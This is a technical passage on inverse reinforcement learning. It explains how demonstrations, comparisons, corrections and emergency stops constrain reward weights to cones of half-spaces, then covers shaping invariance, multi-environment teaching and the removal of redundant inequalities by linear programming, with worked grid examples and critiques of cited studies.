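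Brown and Niekum nevertheless present the two conditions as equivalent. According to their equations, a learner who sees a in state s can infer that a has the highest optimal action value there, which holds exactly when w satisfies the half-spaces. That is correct for the teacher's own weights. Under other weights, the optimal action values come from the policy that is best under those weights, while the feature counts still come from the teacher's policy. The two conditions are guaranteed to agree only if the teacher's policy remains optimal under the new weights in the states that follow a and b.

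How much this matters depends on what the observer saw. If the observer watched the agent all the way to the exit, any weights that explain every move give the path the best value available from each of its cells. Taking another action and then following the agent's policy is at most as good as taking that action and then acting optimally, so its value can't be higher than the path's. The cone therefore contains all the weights that explain the path, though it may also contain some that don't. Where moves can fail, one run may not reach every state the policy leads to, so the observer needs enough runs to cover them.

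If the complete path also yields the policy's whole cone, as the path from state 2 does, that cone contains exactly the weights that make the demonstrated moves optimal, because all the weights in it make the entire policy optimal. The cone is also exact if the demonstrations cover every state the agent could reach from the demonstrated ones by any sequence of actions. The cone from an isolated move is not guaranteed to be exact.

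The distinction affects the teaching method. Brown and Niekum prove that a Bayesian learner who assumes error-free demonstrations rejects a reward exactly when some other action has a higher optimal value than the demonstrated one. This learner therefore applies the true condition, but their teaching algorithm selects demonstrations greedily by counting half-spaces. In their test on 81-cell grids, each demonstration was a single state-action pair. With such demonstrations on the six-cell grid, the algorithm would stop after "down in state 2", and the learner could still settle on (1, −4) and wander forever. The problem was evidently small on the larger grids, but it may explain some of the few states where the learner still acted wrongly. Showing complete paths avoids the problem in the six-cell grid.

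### Alternatives that a person would consider

A learner can avoid guessing the teacher's later actions by comparing whole paths. Let v be a weight vector the learner considers possible, and let μ_v(s) be the counts of a policy that is optimal under v. If the teacher's complete path from s has counts μ(s), then

w·(μ(s) − μ_v(s)) ≥ 0

In the small example, a learner who suspects that z is 100 expects b followed by d. If the learner sees a instead, it can infer x ≥ γz, the inequality missing from the demonstration cone. With enough different vectors v, the intersection of these half-spaces approaches the exact set. However, the learner has to solve a planning problem for each v, which the one-action method avoids.

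In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) proposed this comparison for a different reason. They wanted robots to explain themselves to people through demonstrations, and doubted that people consider every alternative action at each cell of a path. Their example is a delivery robot whose penalty for crossing mud is three times its penalty for taking an action. The robot first takes two extra actions to avoid mud, so the mud penalty is at least twice the action penalty. A person who now thinks the mud penalty is very large would expect the robot to take four extra actions to avoid mud in the next scene. Instead it drives through, so the mud penalty is at most four times the action penalty.

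In that second scene, the one-action method generates alternatives that no reward in this task would lead to. The robot steps off its path once and then follows its own policy again, so it avoids mud at first and drives through it later. According to Lee and colleagues, the method can therefore understate what a person learns, because it leaves out the full detour. It can also overstate what they learn, because it assumes they make comparisons that nobody makes.

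Their program represents a person's beliefs as a region on the unit sphere of weight vectors. It samples weights from the region, computes what each would lead the person to expect, and shows the demonstration whose half-spaces shrink the region most. In an online study, 216 participants watched five to seven demonstrations in each of three small worlds and then predicted the robot's path in new scenes. Some saw demonstrations chosen by this method, and others saw ones chosen with one-action alternatives.

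| Tests | One-action alternatives | Expected alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% correct | 83% correct |
| Hard | 37% correct | 44% correct |

Both differences were statistically significant, but there was no significant difference overall. The drop on easy tests came from participants who received information about all the features at once. They got 75 percent right, compared with 91 percent when the demonstrations introduced the features gradually.

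All the demonstration sets left the same final area of possible weights, so by that measure every group received the same information. The differences between groups must come from the order and choice of examples, which an intersection of half-spaces does not capture. The cones did predict which tests people would find hard. Lee and colleagues graded each test by how many of a person's presumed weights would produce the right path, and participants solved 86 percent of the easy tests, 71 percent of the medium ones and 40 percent of the hard ones.

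Test answers can also supply half-spaces. If a person predicts the wrong path, comparing it with the right one gives a boundary, and the person's weights apparently lie on the wrong side of it. This may contradict what earlier demonstrations should have taught, and a strict intersection could then shrink to zero. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) therefore softened the half-spaces in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*. Their program tracks many candidate weight vectors and, after each demonstration or answer, treats all vectors on the consistent side as equally likely. On the other side, the likelihood falls exponentially with distance from the boundary.

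The experiment had 206 participants and compared three ways of teaching, with the same median number of demonstrations and tests in each. One group saw only demonstrations. A second also took tests and was shown the right answers. The third followed the full program, which added extra demonstrations and tests after mistakes. Regret, the reward a participant's predicted path loses compared with the best path, averaged 0.42 with demonstrations alone and 0.24 with the full program, a reduction of 43 percent. The second group averaged 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either. The result favors adapting lessons to mistakes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the half-spaces, because the full program also gave people more practice where they had failed.

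Narayan's thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025), used the most common wrong answers from the 2024 study as teaching material. One wrong path cut through mud that the robot would avoid, as if the penalty for mud were smaller than the penalty for two actions. Comparing that path with the correct one gives exactly the half-space the person has missed. Some participants explained the error and drew the correct path, while other groups predicted paths themselves, with or without a written explanation.

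The results supported none of the six hypotheses. Thirty-nine people took part, and 30 returned for a second test about a day later. The control group did slightly worse on the second test and the other groups slightly better, but these changes were not significant. The thesis presents them as a sign of better retention, but groups of eight to twelve people are too small to support that conclusion. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

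The written explanations are more useful here. In the two groups that had to explain their answers, 15 of 25 participants reasoned mostly about the costs of features and the trade-offs between them, such as whether a recharge station was worth the extra distance, and two mostly copied earlier demonstrations. This supports the idea that people infer rewards from behavior, although someone can weigh a trade-off without considering every alternative used to compute a cone.

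### Comparisons, corrections and emergency stops

Once the half-spaces come from pairs of complete paths, the preferred path need not be a demonstration. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use this to put four kinds of feedback into the same form. Let Φ(ξ) be the discounted feature counts of a path ξ. If a person prefers ξ⁺ to ξ⁻ and makes no mistakes, then

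w·(Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0

The generalized behavioral equivalence class is the set of weights that satisfy all such inequalities. It equals the policy's cone when the demonstrations cover every state.

In a comparison, the person chooses between any two paths. In a correction, the person replaces the path the robot took with a better one from the same start. An emergency stop means the person would rather the robot stay where it is than continue. A demonstration counts as choosing the demonstrated action over every other action in each state along the path.

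Take a person whose weights in the grid are (−1, −4). The following feedback is consistent with those weights:

| Feedback | Preferred path | Rejected path | Half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 2→5→4→3→0 | 2→1→0 | w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 |
| Emergency stop | stay in 2 for two turns | 2→1→0 | w1 ≤ w0 |
| Comparison | bump twice in 2, then take the detour | 2→1→0 | w1 ≤ 3.786·w0 |
| Comparison | 2→1→0 | bump three times in 2, then take the detour | w1 ≥ 4.317·w0 |

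The correction gives the same half-space as the policy's decision not to take the shortcut, but it requires no assumption about later moves because both paths are complete. The half-space from the emergency stop depends on the length assigned to the halted path. In their main text, Larian and colleagues give it the same length as the full path, which leads to w1 ≤ w0. A proof in their appendix instead assumes that the robot stays where it stopped forever. In the grid, that would give w1 ≤ 9.1·w0, which the weights (−1, −4) violate because standing on a white cell forever gives a lower total reward than walking through the grey one.

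Together, the two comparisons imply that white cells carry a penalty and that the grey penalty is between 3.786 and 4.317 times as large. They leave only 0.4 percent of the square. However many demonstrations of the optimal policy the observer collects, the remaining set cannot be smaller than the policy's cone, which takes up 4.9 percent. An optimal agent doesn't bump into walls, so its behavior doesn't show how it would rank two paths it would never take.

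Larian and colleagues generalize this into three propositions. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a smaller set than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do, because the other kinds of feedback also rank pairs of paths, but only certain pairs. Demonstrations compare an optimal path with others from the same start, corrections also require a common start, and stops compare a path with a halted version of itself. A person who can rank any two paths can supply all of these rankings and more.

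The proofs that the set is strictly smaller assume that at least one comparison adds a constraint the other feedback does not imply. In the grid, the bound w1 ≥ 4.317·w0 is such a constraint when the other feedback is demonstrations. If there are ties, the comparison set can be larger than the demonstration set. This is because, under the paper's definitions, two equally good optimal paths from the same start force an equality on the demonstration set, while comparisons cover only strict preferences.

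A few demonstrations narrow the reward weights more than the same number of comparisons, corrections or emergency stops. Larian and colleagues tested budgets of 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 and 20 queries on a small grid with white and grey cells. For each budget and kind of feedback, they drew 100 random sets of queries and measured the share of the unit disk that satisfied all the resulting inequalities. Demonstrations left the smallest share at every budget, followed in order by comparisons, corrections and stops. A single demonstration narrowed the weights to a thin wedge. A single comparison left a wide wedge, but 15 to 20 comparisons narrowed the weights almost as much as the same number of demonstrations. Additional corrections and stops soon made little difference.

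The paper describes this as a crossover in which comparisons overtake demonstrations. In its measurements, comparisons catch up within 20 queries but do not overtake demonstrations. The theory implies that they eventually would.

Demonstrations lead early partly because the experiment counts each one as a single query, even though it supplies an inequality for every alternative in every state along the path. In the six-cell grid, the path from state 2 supplies twelve inequalities, while a comparison supplies one. A demonstration may also take a person more effort than choosing between two recordings, so measuring the budget in minutes instead of queries could change the ranking.

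A comparison's value also depends on which paths the person has to rank. In another of the paper's simulations, an agent crosses rooms with lava on the floor. When feedback was drawn at random, emergency stops led to less regret on new maps than comparisons did. The stops tended to come just before the agent entered the lava, by far the most heavily penalized feature, whereas two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in whether they touched it.

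## The shape of the cone and what it cannot distinguish

Policies, paths and comparisons all yield inequalities of the form a·w ≥ 0. If w and v both satisfy such an inequality, so does w + v, because a·(w + v) is the sum of two nonnegative numbers. Any positive multiple of w also satisfies it. In the grid, (−1, −4) and (−2, −6) both explain the policy, so their sum (−3, −10) does too. The average of any two rewards in the cone also explains the policy.

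### Half-spaces and rays

A polyhedral cone with a tip has two descriptions. One lists the half-spaces that bound it. The other lists its extreme rays, which are the directions in the cone that are not mixtures of other directions in it. In the grid, the bounding half-spaces are w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539·w0, and the extreme rays are (0, −1) and (−1, −2.539), about 21.5 degrees apart. Any weight vector is a combination of these two rays:

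(w0, w1) = (2.539·w0 − w1)·(0, −1) + (−w0)·(−1, −2.539)

For (−1, −4) the coefficients are 1.461 and 1. Both are nonnegative exactly when the two inequalities hold, so the two descriptions give the same set.

Along (0, −1), white cells carry no penalty, so the agent avoids grey cells but has no reason to head for the exit. Along (−1, −2.539), the grey penalty is just large enough to give the detour and the shortcut equal return. Other policies are therefore also optimal on these rays, and some do badly under the agent's true reward.

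Half-spaces are convenient for testing a given weight vector, and extreme rays are convenient for generating new ones. With two weights there are at most two of each, but with more weights the numbers can differ widely. For example, if there are eight weights and each of the first seven must lie between −w₈ and w₈, the cone has 14 inequalities but 128 extreme rays. Programs therefore usually keep the half-spaces, which also come directly from the behavior.

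### Weights that behavior cannot reveal

Some cones have no tip because they contain whole lines. The lineality space is the set of weights w for which both w and −w lie in the cone. For these weights, Aw ≥ 0 and −Aw ≥ 0, so Aw = 0. The lineality space is therefore the null space of A, and its dimension is the number of features minus the rank of A. In the grid, the rows (−1, 0) and (2.539, −1) already give A rank 2, so the lineality space contains only zero.

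If w and −w both make a policy optimal, the policy has both the highest and the lowest value under w, so all policies must have the same value from any given state. The cone's lineality space therefore consists of the weights under which behavior makes no difference, and it is the same for every policy in the environment. Adding such a vector to the agent's weights shifts the values of all policies from a state by the same amount, so the same policies stay optimal. An observer therefore can't determine this component of the weights by watching more behavior in the same environment, even from agents with other rewards.

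The simplest example is a constant reward in a process that never ends. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in every state adds 10 to the value of every policy. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study such processes using only rewards that are nonnegative and add up to 1. This loses no generality, since adding a large enough constant makes any reward nonnegative, and dividing by the sum only changes the unit.

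A terminal state changes this, because the agent can then stop collecting rewards. The constant vector (−1, −1) lies outside the grid's cone because an agent that receives −1 in every turn, wherever it is, should leave as fast as possible, and the fastest way out from state 2 is the shortcut. Under (1, 1), the agent should never leave. Adding the same number c to both entries of (−1, −4) keeps the policy optimal only if c lies between −0.949 and 1. If the grid's weights had to be nonnegative and add up to 1, none would make the policy optimal.

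The grid does have a hidden direction if the exit gets its own weight. Write the weights in the order exit, white, grey. Under (1, 0.1, 0.1), the agent has no preference among actions, because collecting 0.1 per turn forever is worth 1, the same as leaving at once for a reward of 1. Adding ten times this vector to (−1, −1, −4) gives (9, 0, −3). From state 2, this raises the value of both routes by exactly 10, the detour's from −4.0951 to 5.9049 and the shortcut's from −5.41 to 4.59. The old weights penalize white cells, while the new ones give them zero weight and reward the exit, but no behavior in this grid can distinguish the two. The conclusion that white cells carry a penalty, w0 ≤ 0, therefore depends on the assumption that the exit has the same weight as the other white cells.

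Both examples are cases of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Each state s has a potential h(s), which is zero once the process has ended, and each move from s to s′ earns an extra reward of h(s) − γh(s′). After discounting, the part subtracted at one step cancels the part added at the next, so the return of every path from s rises by exactly h(s). If only state 4 has a potential, equal to 1, the agent loses 0.9 on entering it and gains 1 on leaving it a turn later, which was worth 0.9 at the time of entry. A potential of 10 in every cell adds 1 to each cell's reward and 10 to the exit's, which is the change in the previous paragraph.

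The features must be able to express these changes. If rewards depend only on the state, the addition must be the same for every action, so all actions in a state must lead to the same expected potential. Every cell of the grid borders a wall, so the agent can always stay in place by bumping into one. Staying and moving must therefore lead to equal potentials, which leaves only a constant potential.

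If every state-action pair has its own reward, every potential is available. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) builds each reward from state values and shortfalls, as does *On the Effective Horizon*. The state values are the potentials. The grid has 20 moves from its non-terminal cells, and one can fold the exit's reward into the moves that lead there. Five of the 20 dimensions are potentials and belong to the lineality space. The other 15 are shortfalls of unused moves, each of which gives one ray.

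### How the cones fit together

Every weight vector has at least one optimal policy, so the cones of all policies together cover the whole space of weights. In the grid, they divide the plane into six wedges:

| Weights | An optimal agent | Angle | Optimal deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 | takes the detour from state 2 | 21.5° | 1 |
| 2.539·w0 ≤ w1 ≤ w0 | takes the shortcut from 2 but avoids grey from 4 | 23.5° | 1 |
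| w0 ≤ w1 ≤ 0.1·w0 | also goes through grey from 4 | 39.3° | 2 |
| 0.1·w0 ≤ w1 ≤ 0 | leaves from state 3, otherwise stays on grey forever | 5.7° | 2 |
| w1 ≥ 0 and w1 ≥ w0 | goes to the grey cell and stays there | 135° | 2 |
| w0 ≥ 0 and w0 ≥ w1 | stays on white cells forever | 135° | 216 |

The last column counts the policies that are optimal throughout the wedge. There are 224 such policies across all the wedges, and the other 800 are optimal only along a line between wedges or at zero. Several policies can have the same cone. In the last wedge, for example, it doesn't matter how the agent moves around on the white cells.

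The wedges differ in size, which affects learners that start from a uniform distribution over weights. In three quarters of the plane, the optimal agent never leaves the grid, so such a learner initially expects the agent to stay. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior is biased, using an example with two states and two actions in each. When γ is close to 1, one of the four deterministic policies is optimal in only a sixth of the box of rewards, instead of the quarter an even split would give. They propose limiting the values and advantages that a reward produces, instead of the reward itself, and prove that this gives all deterministic policies equal volume.

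The "behavioral equivalence class" is not an equivalence class in the mathematical sense, because neighboring wedges share a boundary and so having an optimal policy in common is not transitive. The detour is optimal under the weights (−1, −4) and (−1, −2.539), and the shortcut is optimal under (−1, −2.539) and (−1, −2), but no policy is optimal under both (−1, −4) and (−1, −2).

A strict version puts two weight vectors in the same class if they have the same set of optimal policies, so each vector belongs to exactly one class. The grid has 13 such classes: the six wedges without their boundaries, the six rays between them, and zero.

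### The normal cone

Kim and colleagues describe the cone through the set of all possible behaviors. They represent a policy by its occupancy, the share of discounted time it spends on each state-action pair from a fixed start distribution. The occupancies of all policies form a polytope. An optimal policy for a reward r is a point of the polytope that lies as far as possible in the direction of r. The rewards for which the demonstrator's occupancy d_e is such a point form the normal cone:

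N(d_e) = { r : r·(d_e − d) ≥ 0 for every occupancy d }

With two features, one can draw the corresponding picture using feature counts. From state 2 of the grid, the possible counts fill a four-sided figure with these corners:

| Behavior from state 2 | White count | Grey count |
|---|---|---|
| detour | 4.0951 | 0 |
| shortcut | 1.81 | 0.9 |
| go to grey and stay | 1 | 9 |
| stay on white | 10 | 0 |

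Two edges meet at the detour's corner. The edge to the shortcut's corner gives w1 ≤ 2.539·w0, and the edge to the last corner gives w0 ≤ 0. These two inequalities define the normal cone at this corner, so it is the same as the policy's cone.

All rewards in the relative interior of a feasible cone, meaning away from its boundary, belong to one strict class. Kim and colleagues show that each of them makes exactly the smallest face of the polytope containing d_e optimal, whether that face is a corner, an edge or something larger. Suppose some occupancy outside the face tied with d_e under an interior reward r. The cone also contains a reward r′ under which that occupancy is strictly worse than d_e. Moving from r slightly away from r′ would stay inside the cone but make the outside occupancy better than d_e, which is impossible because d_e is optimal under every reward in the cone.

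The definition contains an inequality for every alternative behavior, which would be far too many to list. Kim and colleagues replace them using linear programming duality. A reward r belongs to the set if there are numbers v(s), one per state, that satisfy two conditions:

- v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′) for every state and action.
- The average of v over the start distribution equals the demonstrator's value.

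The first condition makes v(s) an upper limit on the value of any policy from s, and the second means that the demonstrator reaches this limit. For the weights (−1, −2), the exit requires v(0) ≥ −1, so v(1) ≥ −2.9 and v(2) ≥ −3.61. The detour's value is −4.0951, which is below −3.61, so no v satisfies both conditions. To allow for suboptimal demonstrators, the paper lets the demonstrator fall short of the limit by a stated amount.

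Optimality from a fixed start state is a weaker requirement than optimality in every state. If the agent always starts in state 5, the normal cone is the demonstration cone of its path, w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ w0. Lazzati and Metelli state that, in general, a policy is optimal from a given start exactly when its action has the highest optimal action value in every state it reaches. If every state has some chance of being the start, the two requirements are the same.

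The normal cone also has constraints that come from comparing the demonstrated behavior with complete alternatives. In the earlier three-weight example, these include x ≥ γz, which the demonstration cone lacks.

### Several environments

If the same agent acts in several environments that share the same features, its weights must lie in all of the resulting cones. Suppose an agent with weights (−1, −4) also walks around a closed corridor of ten cells. A grey cell lies next to the exit, which is white, and eight more white cells lead around to the exit's other side. From the white cell beside the grey one, the exit is two moves away through grey or eight moves the long way, and the agent goes through grey. From the next cell, the distances are three and seven moves, and it takes the long way. These choices give

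4.795·w0 ≤ w1 ≤ 3.786·w0

This wedge is only 3 degrees wide and lies inside the grid's cone. Watching the agent in the corridor therefore rules out every reward weight that watching it in the grid would, and many more. Larian and colleagues illustrate the same asymmetry with two small grids that differ only in layout.

They also prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave ambiguity about the reward weights. The theorem assumes two finite environments with the same features and true weights, and unlimited feedback without errors, including comparisons between any two paths. Each environment has a span, the set of all weighted sums of the differences in feature counts between pairs of its paths. If the second environment has a difference outside the span of the first, some wrong weight vector fits all possible feedback from the first environment but not all feedback from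 the second.

The proof constructs this vector from the difference in the second environment that lies outside the span. Let u be the component of that difference perpendicular to the span. Adding a multiple of u to the true weights changes no comparison in the first environment, because u has a dot product of zero with every difference there. But u has a nonzero dot product with the difference from the second environment, so adding a large enough multiple with the right sign reverses that comparison.

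The vector u lies in the lineality space of the first environment. The converse can fail, because comparisons between paths from different start states reveal more than optimal behavior does. A potential adds h(2) to the return of every path from state 2 and h(5) to the return of every path from state 5. These offsets cannot be inferred from a policy, but a person who ranks a path from state 2 against a path from state 5 gives evidence about h(2) − h(5).

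The theorem adds nothing in the corridor example, since the differences in the grid already span the whole plane. The corridor helps separately, by supplying tighter inequalities. The same applies to most of the evidence from Larian and colleagues' larger sample. They drew 200 layouts of 2×3 cells with a randomly placed terminal cell, 40 for each number of grey cells from one to five, and computed the weights consistent with all optimal demonstrations. Some layouts left a thin wedge, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much larger region.

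The paper presents this as confirmation of the theorem. But if the terminal cell gives its reward once, as in the six-cell grid, the differences span the plane unless the terminal cell is the only one of its color. The other layouts show that inequalities vary between environments, which is useful to know but does not require the theorem. The true weights also matter, since in the six-cell grid they alone determine whether the wedge is 5.7 or 135 degrees wide.

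Larian and colleagues turn the idea into a teaching algorithm. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most inequalities not yet covered, then picks feedback within the chosen environments in the same way. They generated 50 maps in each of two simulated domains and held out 10 for testing. With demonstrations, the algorithm used 4.3 maps on average in the simpler domain and 5.5 in a domain with lava, while random teaching with the same number of queries used 5.2 and 7.1. In the simpler domain, the rewards learned from the algorithm's choices led to no loss on the held-out maps, unlike those from random teaching. The algorithm removes duplicate inequalities but still counts those that follow from others, so it might select the six-cell grid even after the corridor, although the grid would rule out no further weights.

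With no limit on the choice of environments, almost all the ambiguity disappears. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person who performs many tasks in processes that never end. Each state has a reward θ(s) that stays the same across tasks and is unknown to the observer. In each task, the person maximizes θ + R, where R is a task reward the observer knows. For a driver, R might reward parking the car, while θ covers courtesy and safety. Amin, Jiang and Singh call two rewards behaviorally equivalent if they have the same set of optimal policies in every task, and prove that this happens only if the rewards differ by a constant.

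We can separate two rewards θ and θ′ that differ by more than a constant by using the task reward R = −θ′. A person with reward θ′ then gets zero total reward in every state and has no preference between policies. A person with reward θ still gets less total reward in some state i than in some state j. If the choice in i is between staying there and moving to j permanently, staying is suboptimal only for the person with reward θ.

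The result is this strong partly because the known task rewards R fix the scale of w. They turn a·w ≥ 0 into a·(w + R) ≥ 0, whose boundary need not pass through zero, so the remaining set can be bounded. Without known rewards, w and 2w cannot be distinguished, however many environments are used. The result also requires rewards that depend only on the state. If they could also depend on the next state, potential-based shaping would cancel along every path in every environment and could not be detected.

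An observer who can choose the tasks can find θ quickly. Amin and colleagues fix one reference state with reward zero and let the person either stay in a state s or move permanently to the reference state. Staying shows that θ(s) + R(s) is at least zero, and moving shows that it is at most zero. Each task halves the possible range of θ(s) for every state at once. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten tasks are enough to find each one to within a thousandth.

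If the environment is fixed and only the task reward can vary, then whatever task rewards the observer picks, they cannot reveal the component of θ along a direction in which all policies have the same total. Components along other directions can be hard to learn if policies differ only slightly in those directions. The paper measures this by subtracting the average from the policies' feature vectors and taking the smallest singular value of the resulting matrix. The bound on the error in θ is inversely proportional to this value.

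When the learner controls neither the environment nor the task reward, it may never identify θ, because the same task could repeat forever. The paper therefore bounds the number of mistakes instead. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts optimally for the one at its center. If its policy is more than ε worse than optimal, that counts as a mistake and the learner sees a demonstration, which cuts the ellipsoid through its center. With d unknown weights, the number of mistakes is at most proportional to d²·log(d/ε), however many tasks follow.

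## Removing redundant inequalities with linear programming

The number of inequalities grows with the number of states, but the number of weights stays the same. A grid of a million white and grey cells gives almost three million inequalities, yet if the weights that explain the policy form a wedge, two inequalities are enough to describe it. Most of the others come from easier choices. In the six-cell grid, the agent crosses two extra white cells to avoid the grey one, so we would expect it to also avoid grey in state 4, where the white route is just as short as the grey one.

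An inequality is redundant if dropping it leaves the cone unchanged, and essential otherwise. Removing redundant inequalities is useful when a later step processes the remaining inequalities individually, as when a teacher looks for demonstrations that convey each of them. It is not worthwhile for checking a few weight vectors, because checking a vector of eight weights against 243 inequalities takes 1,944 multiplications, which is less work than testing one inequality for redundancy.

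### When an inequality is redundant

Let a be the normal of one inequality and a₁, …, a_n the normals of the others. The inequality a·w ≥ 0 is redundant if and only if

a = λ₁a₁ + … + λ_n a_n, with every λ_j ≥ 0

This is Farkas' lemma. One direction follows directly. If a = Σ λ_j a_j with every λ_j ≥ 0, and w satisfies the other inequalities a_j·w ≥ 0, then a·w = Σ λ_j(a_j·w) is a sum of nonnegative terms and is therefore nonnegative.

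For the other direction, suppose that a is not such a combination. We need a weight vector that violates the inequality for a but satisfies all the others. The nonnegative combinations of a₁, …, a_n form a cone K. Let p be the point of K closest to a, which exists because finitely many vectors generate K, and let w = p − a.

If we move from p in the direction of any a_j, we stay inside K, so we cannot get closer to a. This means a_j·w ≥ 0. Stretching or shrinking p also keeps us inside K and brings us no closer to a, so p is perpendicular to w. Since a = p − w, we get a·w = −w·w, which is negative.

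In the grid, take a = (2.539, −1), the normal from the shortcut in state 2. The nonnegative combinations of the other normals fill the region between the directions (1, −1) and (−1, 0). The closest point to a in this region is about (1.77, −1.77), which gives w = (−0.77, −0.77). These weights penalize white and grey cells equally and satisfy the other fourteen inequalities. An agent with these weights would take the shortcut, so the inequality for a is essential.

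### The test for one row

If each inequality is a row of the matrix A, the whole procedure has four steps:

1. Drop the rows that contain only zeros.
2. Divide each remaining row by its length.
3. Keep one copy of each row and drop the duplicates.
4. Test the remaining rows one at a time, deleting each redundant row before testing the next.

Brown and Niekum use these steps in their teaching algorithm. The first three are cheap and may already remove most of the list. The test in the last step is a linear program, a problem in which a linear function is minimized or maximized subject to linear inequalities. For row i, the program is:

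minimize a_i·w subject to a_j·w ≥ 0 for every other row j still in the list, and a_i·w ≥ −1

The zero vector satisfies all these constraints, so the minimum is never above 0. If the other rows imply row i, a_i·w cannot be negative and the minimum is exactly 0. If they do not, some w satisfies them and makes a_i·w negative. Multiplying this w by a positive number keeps the other rows satisfied, so we can scale it until a_i·w = −1. Row i is therefore redundant if the minimum is 0 and essential if it is −1.

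Without the last constraint, a_i·w ≥ −1, the program would have no minimum for any essential row, because scaling up w would lower a_i·w without limit. Fukuda (2004), in *Is there any efficient algorithm to remove redundant inequalities from a system*, gives the same test for general systems, also relaxing the tested inequality's original limit by 1. Brown and Niekum's appendix describes the test without a bound and compares the optimal value with the original limit. This works only if the code keeps the row when the solver returns "unbounded". Code that treats a missing optimum as zero would delete the essential rows. Leaving row i in the program with its original limit, a_i·w ≥ 0, is also a mistake, because the minimum is then always 0 and every row looks redundant.

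Anyone can also check the solver's answer from its output with a few multiplications. If a row is essential, the solution w is a set of weights that only this row excludes. If a row is redundant, the multipliers that the solver reports for the constraints are the coefficients λ_j from Farkas' lemma.

### Why deletion cannot wait

Twelve of the grid's fifteen rows are the inequality w0 ≤ 0. If a program doesn't remove duplicates first, it finds each of the twelve redundant, because the other eleven imply it. If it marks redundant rows and deletes them all at the end, it loses the condition w0 ≤ 0. Only w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 remains, and the share of weight vectors that satisfy the system rises from 4.9 percent to half. If the program instead deletes each redundant row as soon as it finds it, the last copy of w0 ≤ 0 has no duplicate left and is kept.

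Paulraj and Sumathi (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Redundant Constraints Identification Methods in Linear Programming Problems*, test each constraint against all the others without deleting any in between. They distinguish strongly redundant constraints, whose boundary never touches the permitted region, from weakly redundant ones, whose boundary does. In their worked example, one constraint limits a sum to 30, while the other constraints already keep it at or below 21.67. The limit of 30 is therefore strongly redundant, and a program can delete it at any time.

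Avis and Jordan (2024), in *Parallel Redundancy Removal in lrslib with Application to Projections*, point out that only weakly redundant constraints can lead to the mistake with the twelve rows. Unfortunately, every redundant constraint on a cone is weakly redundant, because its boundary touches the cone at zero.

If the cone is full-dimensional, its list of essential rows is unique up to positive scaling, so separate processors can test the rows independently once duplicates are removed. If the weights must satisfy an equation, however, inequalities that look different can be equivalent. Avis and Jordan give an example with the equation 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ = 0 and the inequalities x₁ ≥ 0 and −6 − x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 0. Adding twice the equation to the second inequality turns it into x₁ ≥ 0, so each inequality makes the other redundant, and two processors testing them separately would delete both. Ties between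 optimal actions create such equations among reward weights, and the minimal list is then no longer unique.

### From fifteen rows to two

Scaling the grid's fifteen nonzero rows to length 1 and dropping duplicates leaves four directions, and the linear programs remove two of these:

| Direction | Rows | Unit normal | Test value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −1) | 1 | (0.0995, −0.9950) | 0 | equals (2.539, −1) + 2.439·(−1, 0) |
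| (−1, 0) | 12 | (−1, 0) | −1 | only this row excludes (1, −4) |
| (2.539, −1) | 1 | (0.9304, −0.3665) | −1 | only this row excludes (−1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | 1 | (0.7071, −0.7071) | 0 | equals (2.539, −1) + 1.539·(−1, 0) |

In the combination for (1, −1), the agent accepts 2.539 units of white, after discounting, in place of one unit of grey. It would therefore also accept one unit of white in place of one unit of grey, because the other 1.539 units of white are not rewarding (w0 ≤ 0).

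With two weights, we can check the result without a linear program. The four normals point in the directions −21.5, −45, −84.3 and −180 degrees. A normal between two others is a nonnegative combination of them if those two are less than 180 degrees apart. The outermost normals are 158.5 degrees apart, so only they are essential, and the cone's opening angle is 180 − 158.5 = 21.5 degrees.

We can also check a row against the extreme rays of the wedge. The row is redundant if both rays satisfy it. For (1, −1), the dot products with the rays (0, −1) and (−1, −2.539) are 1 and 1.539, the same as the coefficients in the table. For long lists, Fukuda suggests selecting a few essential rows, computing the rays of the larger cone they define, and dropping every other row that all these rays satisfy. This shortcut is limited to problems with few weights, because the number of rays can grow exponentially.

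### The cost of the tests

The simple pass solves one linear program for each of the m rows. Each program has up to m constraints, and the programs get smaller as the pass deletes rows. For the 81-cell grids in Brown and Niekum's experiments, that means at most 243 programs in eight unknowns, which a computer can solve quickly. With 40,000 rows, the running time becomes noticeable.

Linear programming is hard to avoid. According to *canonical representations of polyhedra* (2004), removing redundancy is polynomially equivalent to linear programming, so a fast general method for either problem would give a fast method for the other. Paulraj and Sumathi compared the linear-programming test with four other methods and recommended a heuristic that needed less computation and flagged more constraints as redundant. On a benchmark problem with 51 constraints, the heuristic flagged 30 and the linear-programming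 test flagged 21. But a correct linear-programming test flags every constraint that is safe to remove, because any such constraint must be redundant given all the others. Either the heuristic removed at least nine essential constraints, or the two methods did not work with the same set of constraints.

The heuristic was also designed for optimization problems, and it uses the objective function and the points where constraints cross the coordinate axes. A cone has no objective function, and all its boundaries cross the axes at zero. Another of the five methods divides by the constraints' right-hand sides, which are all zero for a cone. A third compares each constraint with upper and lower limits on the individual variables. If every weight may range from −1 to 1, every constraint excludes some choice of weights, so this method removes nothing.

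### Clarkson's method

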